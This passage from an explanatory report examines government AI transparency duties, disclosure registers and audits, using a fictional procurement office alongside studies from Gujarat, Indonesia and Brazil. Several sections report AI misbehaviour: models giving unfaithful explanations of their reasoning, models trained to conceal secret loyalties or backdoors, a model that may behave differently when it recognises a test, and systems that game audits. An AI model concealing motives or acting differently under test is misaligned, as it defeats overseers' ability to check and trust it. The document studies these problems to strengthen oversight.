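The Tribunal Supremo agreed that the state held the copyright and that publication could create security risks. But it held that these interests don't automatically rule out access, and that the authorities must weigh them against the public interest in each case. It added that developers can usually foresee security risks and design systems to withstand them. Access mattered more here because BOSCO granted or refused a social right without giving any reason.

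Civio had no application of its own in the system and didn't need one, because Spanish law gives everybody a right to public information. Someone who finds an error in BOSCO's code may help every household it affects, whereas the Austrian customer can use her explanation to challenge only the decision about her. However, most applicants can't read code, so they still need an explanation of their own result.

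BOSCO also applies fixed rules, so its code contains nearly everything about how it decides. The procurement office's equivalent code might be a few lines that send a bid to a language model and read back a number, and publishing those lines would reveal very little.

### When a model gives its own reasons

The office could ask the model to explain its scores. It would get a clear and confident answer, but the model generates that answer the same way it generates any other text, and the answer may not describe what produced the scores.

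Researchers at Anthropic found a simple example of a model's explanation not matching its computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

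*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

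Models explain their reasoning more faithfully when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Systematic contradictions of this kind appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. These models are all old now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The higher figures from tests with planted hints may still be more relevant to procurement, because a hidden instruction in a bid is such a hint.

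Tests from 2026 were harder because they used models trained to conceal a motive. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models rarely revealed whom they were trained to serve, and pushing the models in *AuditBench* towards honesty often produced false confessions. Admissions of bias therefore need checking as much as denials do.

Human officials give false reasons too, sometimes without realising it, and the law has never required them to describe their own psychology accurately. A court usually asks whether the stated reason is true and sufficient. The model's explanation is useful for this. If the stated reason for taking marks off firm A is that its bid contained no safety plan, the firm can point to the plan on page 12. But the explanation can't establish that nothing else affected the score.

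Experiments can provide some of that evidence. Suppose the model gives firm B 85 for quality and cites its detailed safety plan. The office removes the plan, scores the bid twenty times and gets an average of 84. It then puts the plan back, changes only the firm's name, and gets 76. The name affected the score much more than the plan did, even though the model cited the plan. This is close to the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested, but experiments only detect influences that somebody thinks of testing.

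The office can also reduce what needs explaining by having the model report facts, such as how many qualified staff a bid lists, and using a published formula to turn them into marks. Bidders could then check each fact and redo the calculation. The office would still need somebody's judgement on qualities that can't be reduced to a list of facts, such as good design.

A duty to give reasons should therefore require more than a paragraph of explanation written by the model. On appeal, the office should have to reproduce the score and show by experiment that the stated reason affected it. If it can't, the panel should disregard the score and have people mark the bid again. With 800 appeals a year and a failure rate of 5%, people would have to re-mark 40 bids.

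## Do disclosure requirements work?

An appeal is useful only to someone who knows that a model helped decide her case. Governments have therefore begun to require institutions to disclose their automated systems even if nobody asks. Institutions have disclosed thousands of systems under these rules. But nearly all of the rules let the institution decide whether a system is covered, so outsiders cannot tell how many systems have been left out.

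### Four duties

"Transparency" can mean any of four duties. Notice means telling a person that a machine made or influenced a decision about them. Explanation means telling them how. Registration means publishing that a system exists, with a description anyone can read. Logging means keeping records of what the system did, for an inspector or a court. The table applies these duties to the fictional procurement office.

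| Duty | What the office would do | What this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell each bidder that a model scores the bids | Secrecy about the use of AI |
| Explanation | Give each loser its scores and the reasons | Forgery in the bidder's own file, or a wrong rule |
| Registration | Publish the model's purpose, supplier and owner | Secrecy, and sometimes capture |
| Logging | Keep every prompt, score and change for inspectors | Forgery and capture |

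Notice, explanation and registration would not have exposed the manager who diverted a contract to firm B. Firm A already knew that a model scored the bids, the letter explaining the decision to it contained plausible numbers, and a register would have shown the official 60/40 weights. An inspector could have caught him by reading the logs, but only if somebody outside the office held an earlier fingerprint to compare them with.

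Explanation works better when the false record is about the person who receives the explanation. If a bank tells a customer that it closed her account because a federal file lists her as dead, she at least knows which record to dispute. Registration can help expose capture when people read many entries in the register together and see, for example, that one company supplies the systems of ten agencies.

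### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains all four duties, but mostly for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing, border control or welfare. The developer must build the system to log events automatically, and must give the organisation that uses it instructions covering its accuracy, its limits and how to read the logs. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The organisation must tell people when the system is helping to make decisions about them, and anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role. High-risk systems go into an EU database, where public authorities also register their use of them, but the public can't read the entries for policing, migration and border control.

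Most of this has yet to take effect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, people mostly have to rely on data protection law, as the Austrian phone customer did.

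Even after 2027, the Act will leave gaps. Public procurement is not one of the listed fields, so the procurement office would not have to make any of these disclosures to losing bidders. The Act probably would not have covered Robodebt either. It covers AI that reclaims benefits, but not software that only applies rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's income averaging.

The United Kingdom's main instrument, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), covers only registration. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government bodies to publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. This includes pilots, and tools that only sort or score cases for an official. A British ministry that scored bids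 with a model would have to publish a record. The policy does not cover a civil servant's use of an assistant such as Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting.

No statute requires compliance with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, a minister told Parliament that the government enforces it through spending controls, so a team asking for money for a tool must first commit to publishing a record.

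US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, a requirement Congress put into law in 2022. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* explains that the inventories leave out the Department of Defense, the intelligence community and other uses that agencies don't make public, such as those for national security. Agencies must also say which uses are "high-impact", meaning the output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. Those uses require testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. The White House budget office told agencies to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements by 3 April 2026.

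Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to use a questionnaire to rate a system's likely impact from level I to level IV, and to publish the result before putting the system into use. Agencies must tell people in advance that a decision will be automated and explain the decision afterwards. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Since November 2025, Canada has also published a register of federal AI systems.

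### How much governments have disclosed

At first, a legal charity listed far more of the British government's automated tools than the government did. The Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) contained 41 tools at its launch in February 2023 and 55 by October. The official repository held seven records in March 2024, a month after the government made the ATRS mandatory. Some of the charity's 55 tools may fall outside the ATRS, but probably not most of them. Computer Weekly reported that only eight of the 32 bodies answering a survey by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, "always or usually" complied. Stuart's *Updated PLP resource on government’s use of automatic decision making*, a 2024 post on the advice website rightsnet, reports that the charity rated 38 of its 55 tools as low in transparency and one as high.

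The number of official records has since grown quickly. LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’* cites a parliamentary committee's count of 33 in January 2025. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives 59 by May. *Designing transparency for government AI*, published after 2025, gives 125, and *Document type*, an undated page about the government website's search index, gives 155. Tying money to publication may have helped, but the government also gave public bodies tailored support in writing records.

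Nobody can say what share of the tools in use this represents. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* claims that by December 2025 departments had published records for every tool covered by the rules that they had identified by March that year. It calls this "a full picture" of central government services. But the departments identified the tools themselves, and the claim doesn't cover their associated public bodies, many of which run frontline services. Police forces are also outside the mandate, and the Home Office doesn't keep a central record of the AI contracts they sign, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Crime Agency and Police*.

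The US figures are larger and just as hard to interpret. Agencies reported about 700 uses of AI in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and roughly 3,600 in 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which is more than a quarter of the 2025 increase. A NASA spokeswoman said the agency's use of AI had not changed much, but it had begun to include research projects it had previously left out. The 2024 inventory had therefore omitted hundreds of NASA projects, and the totals don't show how many other agencies have similar gaps.

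An agency can also remove information after publishing it. The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the border agency had downgraded an identity tool for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and had deleted the risk information it published in January. The department explained why it downgraded another tool, a visa database with facial recognition. Readers could spot the deletion by comparing the update with the January version, so publishing an inventory helps outsiders notice changes even when the rules are weak.

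Published entries can also be uninformative. A Canadian government consultation in early 2026 found that officials often left the register's fields on human oversight blank or filled them in inconsistently, according to Head Topics' *Ottawa Updates Federal AI Register Amid Union Training Concerns*. Readers could not tell from labels such as "AI-assisted" whether a system advised an official or decided by itself, which is the first thing they would need to know to identify an AI-run institution. Australia has required agencies to publish AI statements since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many were uninformative or hard to locate, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

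### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 extends disclosure requirements to private employers. It covers software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

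*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what applicants could find a few months later. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The search and the employers' replies to later emails turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so other kinds of employer may behave differently. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they may have missed notices that people receive only after applying.

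The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. For example, an employer that gives the score 49% of the weight and an interview 51% can reasonably claim to be exempt, while a competitor that reverses the weights must publish an audit of the same software. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

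New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

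The city's record on its own systems is also mixed. In August 2026, the comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report what they used, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate these tools and take complaints, was due by June. By August, the city had budgeted six positions for the office but announced nothing further.

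### When silence is lawful or safer

An employer that has run an audit may still prefer not to publish it, because it could become evidence in a lawsuit. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio, but under a long-standing rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 can lead to an investigation.

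The fine for staying silent may be smaller than the expected legal cost of publishing. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, although the law is unclear about whether each applicant or job advert counts as a separate violation. Suppose that publishing a ratio of 0.7 raises an employer's chance of losing a $10 million case by six percentage points. Publishing would then have an expected cost of $600,000, so staying silent would be cheaper even if the city were certain to impose the full $547,500.

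The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. The researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as measurement errors.

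The disclosure requirement did change at least one employer's behaviour. The employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York. This could benefit applicants if the tools were biased, but the law doesn't require employers to publish anything about bias in the human decisions that replace the tools.

Public agencies don't face quite the same lawsuits, but they have exemptions from disclosure. The ATRS policy bases these on freedom of information law. If a department could lawfully withhold a detail from someone who asked for the full record, it may leave that detail out. It may withhold the whole record only in the rare case where it could refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. Under the policy, departments should avoid using commercial confidentiality too broadly and should tell suppliers about the need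 for disclosure before buying a tool.

The Home Office's AI tools for asylum cases show how much an agency can lawfully withhold. In June 2026, the British information regulator (ICO) ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could refuse a request for information about the evaluation of its pilots. It accepted exemptions for policy still in development and for information given in confidence. Some results are public, however. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, cites pilot evaluations in which 9% of the AI's case summaries were too flawed to use. It adds that caseworkers don't have to check the output against the original documents, and it wants the Home Office to register both asylum tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Since the tools' existence is already public, the ATRS policy's own test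 would seem to let the Home Office leave some details out of a record, but not withhold the whole record.

### Commercial models and missing logs

Registration shows that an agency uses a model, but not what its officials ask the model to do. This gap matters most in military, intelligence and police work. Forethought cites reports that the US government has already used Anthropic's model Claude in its raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and for targeting in the conflict with Iran.

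The company that supplies a model runs the software, so it could look for suspicious requests. But according to Forethought, government contracts often require zero data retention, which means that the company doesn't keep the prompts and answers. An agency has good reasons to ask for this. Storing its prompts on a company's server would give spies another place to steal them from, and the company has no obvious right to read a citizen's tax file. But without these records, the company can't later investigate whether officials used its model to, say, draw up a list of the government's critics.

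An agency can keep its own log of AI use even under zero data retention. Forethought proposes requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use and treating them as federal records, which US officials may not destroy without authorisation. Journalists could then request the logs that are not secret. But the agency would still hold the logs, so an overseer should regularly receive fingerprints of them, which can be used to detect later changes.

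Forethought also wants software to flag suspicious AI behaviour automatically to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the secret one that reviews US intelligence surveillance. It argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they "think out loud" and leave records that other AI systems can read. The evidence on models' written reasoning makes the first advantage doubtful. Records of which files a system opened and which commands it ran are probably more useful.

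People also need to review automatic flags. Suppose an agency has a million exchanges with a model each month, of which ten are abusive. A monitor that catches 90% of abuses and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will flag nine real cases and about 1,000 false ones. The overseers can review them all if each takes ten minutes, but not if each requires a day of reading a classified case file.

Some abuses will come to light only if somebody reports them. Jeremiah Schofield's allegations about the Social Security death file reached the public because he took them outside the agency. Forethought proposes changing whistleblower law for national security work, especially to let people in that field speak to Congress. It also proposes giving the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, more capacity to examine AI there. A whistleblower still has to know what is happening, so these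 protections will help less as fewer people take part in each decision.

### Cost, classification and delay

Storing logs is cheap, but reading them takes time. If the procurement office keeps a megabyte for each of its 5,000 bids, a year's log fits on a memory stick. An inspector who spends an hour on each bid in a random 5% sample needs 250 hours. The British policy leaves out many small public bodies that don't deal with the public, to avoid burdening them for little benefit. It would also be reasonable to require less detail about a chatbot that gives opening hours than about a system that stops benefit payments.

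Classification is harder to deal with, because the agencies with the most power over people also have the best grounds for secrecy. Judges, legislators and inspectors with security clearance could still read the logs, but they can be too few or too deferential, and the public can't easily tell whether they are doing their job. Comprehensive logs are also dangerous, because a government that wanted to punish disloyal staff could search them for officials who had asked a model whether an order was lawful.

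Any of these duties can delay a useful system. Forethought takes this objection seriously because a democracy that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind foreign rivals. The American inventories have not obviously slowed adoption. Agencies reported nearly 70% more uses in 2025, though some of that increase came from better reporting. Stricter duties could slow agencies more. If an agency has to finish testing and an impact assessment before April but can't, it may have to switch off a system that people rely on, or keep running it and publish the paperwork late, in July.

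## When do audits find the truth?

Disclosure rules mostly leave an institution to describe itself, whereas an audit has an outsider examine it. The auditor may find fraud, and the fear of discovery may prevent it. Governments have used auditors for much longer than they have used AI, so the best evidence on when audits work comes from studies of polluting factories, village roads and town halls.

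### When cheating doesn't pay

Let p be the chance of an audit, d the chance that the auditor finds and reports the fraud, F the penalty and g the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay if

p × d × F > g

Suppose a supplier to the fictional procurement office can gain €200,000 by forging documents. If the office audits 5% of its contracts and the auditors expose half the frauds they examine, the supplier has a 2.5% chance of being punished, so the penalty has to exceed €8 million to deter it. If the office audits 20% and the auditors expose 90%, the chance is 18% and a penalty of about €1.1 million is enough. Most suppliers don't have €8 million, and raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay doesn't deter it any further.

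Capture is more profitable than a single forgery. The suppliers' cartel described earlier stood to gain €5 million a year, so deterring it would take a penalty of about €28 million, even with the stricter audits. But capture also leaves more for an auditor to find. If ten of the 1,000 contracts are rigged, an auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of them, and one who checks 200 has about an 89% chance.

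The formula assumes a cheat who knows the odds and cares only about money. It also treats d as fixed, although a supplier who stands to gain €200,000 can offer the auditor part of it. A bribe may be unnecessary if the supplier decides whether to rehire the auditor next year.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, stopped a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify any auditor who filed a false report. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them 24,000 rupees on average. Honest work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

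Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 plants in two regions that had to have such an audit and placed about half, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
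- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The engineers also visited some plants that remained under the old rules. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the auditors at these plants had reported that only 7% of readings were above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

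Under the new rules, such false readings fell by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The plants also responded, cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often stayed above the limit. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

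Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the reforms depend on each other, because if plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone rechecks the readings. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while only 14% of the engineers' readings fell there.

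### Village roads and audit lotteries

Auditing more often helps less if the auditor can't prove theft or nobody punishes it. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied government-funded road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. Before construction began, his survey staff announced at meetings in randomly chosen villages that the government would certainly audit their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%.

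His team measured theft independently by digging samples from each finished road, asking local suppliers about prices and interviewing workers about their wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much sand and rock disappears without theft. A 25-fold increase in the chance of an audit, announced in advance, cut missing spending by eight percentage points, or less than a third. Almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages.

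The weak points were d and F. The government's auditors mostly found procedural faults, which could not prove a crime, and prosecutions were rare. The main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have moved to where auditors weren't looking. Similarly, a manager in the procurement office who expects an audit of the scores might manipulate the eligibility rules instead.

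Olken also tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total losses did not measurably fall. The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, probably because villagers had a stronger reason to watch their own pay. Similarly, a firm that loses a bid will check its own score but has little reason to check contracts it never bid for.

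Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent a team of 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. Headquarters also chooses by lot which projects they inspect, so the auditors can't steer the inquiry towards or away from anybody. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others facing their first audit, and found that corruption was 8% lower in the first group. This is a relative reduction, so if 30% of the money was going astray, as the researchers estimate from a sample of audit reports, the share would fall to about 27.6%.

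An audit raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. In a model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, fear of legal action explained 72% of the fall in corruption, far more than fear of losing an election. Where local media could spread the news, each additional audit of a neighbour also lowered corruption by 7.5%. The audits did not reduce mere mismanagement. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that the same audits removed corrupt politicians from office but did little to change bureaucrats' behaviour.

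The closest parallel to the procurement office is an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues describe. Brazil's auditors told 120 municipalities that 30 of them would be drawn for an audit a year later. The announcement raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing procedures involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

### What carries over to AI

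The lessons about auditors apply almost unchanged to AI audits, because the people who audit AI also need to be paid and want to be hired again. A company that tests the procurement model and hopes to win next year's contract has much the same reason to be lenient as a pollution auditor in Gujarat.

Rechecking should be easier with software, because a stored copy of a model doesn't change and a second auditor can put the same 1,000 questions to it. The answers may still vary a little from run to run, but repeating the questions can show how much. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. An auditor in Indonesia learned about one road at a time, whereas one audit of a model examines something that affects every contract, though any flaw the auditor misses also affects every contract.

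The right answer is harder to establish here than in Gujarat, where engineers could measure particulates against a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. No instrument shows the correct quality mark for a bid or a hidden preference for firm B. This also makes d hard to estimate, since the frauds that auditors miss don't appear in their reports. Exercises in which researchers plant a hidden objective in a model and ask auditors to find it serve roughly the same purpose as Olken's test roads. A government could require would-be auditors to pass such an exercise, though real fraudsters may hide things better than researchers do.

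Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for a few hundred plants in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can examine a leading AI model in depth, and if only three can, a developer can stay on good terms with all of them.

### What an auditor needs to see

The more an auditor can see, the higher d should be. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an auditor should have, because it provides evidence about the system itself, not just a description of it. The auditor can choose the questions, doesn't need to understand the model's workings, and has less opportunity to leak the developer's secrets.

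*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) agrees that queries are useful but argues that auditors should have much more access. Queries can cover only a tiny part of what somebody might type and are unreliable for finding backdoors. Auditors who could only query the secretly loyal models described earlier, and didn't know whom the models served, also found no sign of the loyalty.

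*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible kinds of access in more detail. It deals with testing whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as a cyberattack, but an auditor looking for favouritism would need similar access. The table applies the paper's categories to the procurement office.

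| Access | What the auditor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: questions and answers | Compare the answers to many inputs | Score one bid under two firms' names |
| Grey-box: some internal values, and further training | See how likely the model was to give each answer, or train it to draw out hidden behaviour | Find that firm B's name makes a high score more likely |
| White-box: full access to the model's internals | Search the internals for hidden behaviour | Look for a phrase that sets off a backdoor |
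| Training data | See what the model could have learned | Find examples that reward firm B |
| Internal documents | Compare private findings with public claims | Find a failed test that the office never mentioned |

Seeing the probabilities behind a model's answers can save an auditor a lot of work. Suppose the model gives a bid 85 for quality whether it comes from firm A or firm B. A black-box auditor would need many runs to notice a slight preference, but a grey-box auditor might see at once that the bid has a 55% chance of scoring 85 or more with A's name on it and a 70% chance with B's.

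Without internal documents, an auditor has to trust the company about its own tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once told the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The full reports would have let METR judge that for itself. Such reports could also show whether a company had published only the results obtained with its safeguards on.

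Evaluators also need time. With three weeks or less, they can usually find only the obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a longer period can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators study an old version.

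Developers' main objection to deeper access is security. Even the probabilities behind a model's answers can help somebody work out its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving auditors accounts that expire, and recording what they open. They would also give auditors more access when more is at stake, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access where the decision to release a model depends on the result. The procurement office can ask for this access in its contract, but a supplier that only resells another company's model may have no right to grant it.

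### Systems that behave for the test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the system behaves the same way for the auditor as for everybody else. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Every laboratory reading was accurate, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen, which had installed the software in about 11 million cars, admitted the deception in 2015.

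The manager of the procurement office could do the same with a few lines of code that send the auditor's questions to a model that applies the official 60/40 weights and real bids to one that applies 50/50. A model may also recognise a test without anyone arranging for it to. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but this may be because it could tell it was being tested.

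An auditor can run the equivalent of a road test by examining the system at work. The auditor could submit bids through ordinary supplier accounts, identical except for the firm's name, and withdraw them before the award. The auditor could also have the model rescore 100 old bids whose scores were logged before anyone knew of the audit. If firm B's bids averaged 85 in real use and average 76 in the test, something differs between the test and real use. This comparison works only if an outside witness holds a fingerprint of the log. The auditor also needs proof that the model being examined is the one in use, which is a separate technical problem.

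Surprise visits also help. In Gujarat, plants and auditors agreed on visit dates in advance, so a plant could run its pollution-control equipment for the day. The engineers who rechecked the readings came unannounced.

An institution can also choose what data the auditor sees, without changing the system. Suppose the procurement office receives 5,000 bids, 1,000 from newcomers and 4,000 from established firms. Before the model scores anything, an eligibility rule that requires a particular certificate removes half of the newcomers' bids but only a tenth of the established firms' bids. The office then gives the auditor only the scored bids.

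| | Newcomers | Established firms | Newcomers' rate ÷ established firms' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids submitted | 1,000 | 4,000 | |
| Bids scored | 500 | 3,600 | |
| Contracts won | 100 | 900 | |
| Success rate, scored bids | 20% | 25% | 0.80 |
| Success rate, all bids | 10% | 22.5% | 0.44 |

The office just meets the 0.8 rule of thumb that New York's auditors had in mind on the data supplied, but it falls far short when all the bids are counted. The shortfall doesn't prove that the certificate requirement is unfair, since the certificate may be necessary for the work. But an auditor who never sees the rejected bids won't know to ask whether it is.

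Finally, the office can secretly commission several audits and publish only the best. If an unfair system has a 10% chance of passing any one audit by luck, it has about a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. Some New York employers paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. A requirement to announce every audit before it starts would make selective publication harder.

### The audit rules of 2026

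Lawmakers in two American states took up independent audits of AI in 2026. The strictest of the new laws is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. California and New York already required developers to publish safety plans, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers followed them.

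According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a software distributor's summary, adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days.

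California's governor signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813, sponsored by Sen. Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models, according to his office. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. AGORA's *California AB 1405* summarises the March version of the bill, which included a ban on conflicts of interest and a state agency to receive reports of auditors' misconduct.

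The fourth set of rules is a legally non-binding accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them.

| | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Who checks the auditor? |
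|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The state and the public can read a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | No | Presumably the company that wants the assessment | A state agency sets requirements |
| California AB 1405 | Only if another law requires it | Depends on the other law | A state agency keeps the register |
| White House accord | No | Presumably the company | An overseer whom Trump said he would name |

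Illinois therefore keeps the arrangement that did the most damage in Gujarat, where the audited plant chose and paid its auditor. A ban on financial interests stops an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the auditor still has a reason to please the developer so that it is hired again. Sending the report to the state helps only if somebody there tests its claims. Gujarat's regulator received every audit report but mostly just filed them, because it assumed they were unreliable. California's register could make it easier to exclude a dishonest auditor, but Gujarat had the power to do that too. The publication rule is an improvement, because rival researchers and journalists can compare a public report with the model's behaviour.

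The penalties in Illinois are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an audit is certain and the auditor has a 50% chance of finding and reporting a violation, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $500,000. The smallest developer under the law takes in $500,000 in about nine hours. Bad publicity may cost a developer more than the fine, and some would comply anyway.

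The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer follows its own protocols, so a developer with vague protocols can pass more easily than one with demanding ones. The protocols also concern catastrophic risks, which are far more serious than a model giving firm B three extra marks for quality.

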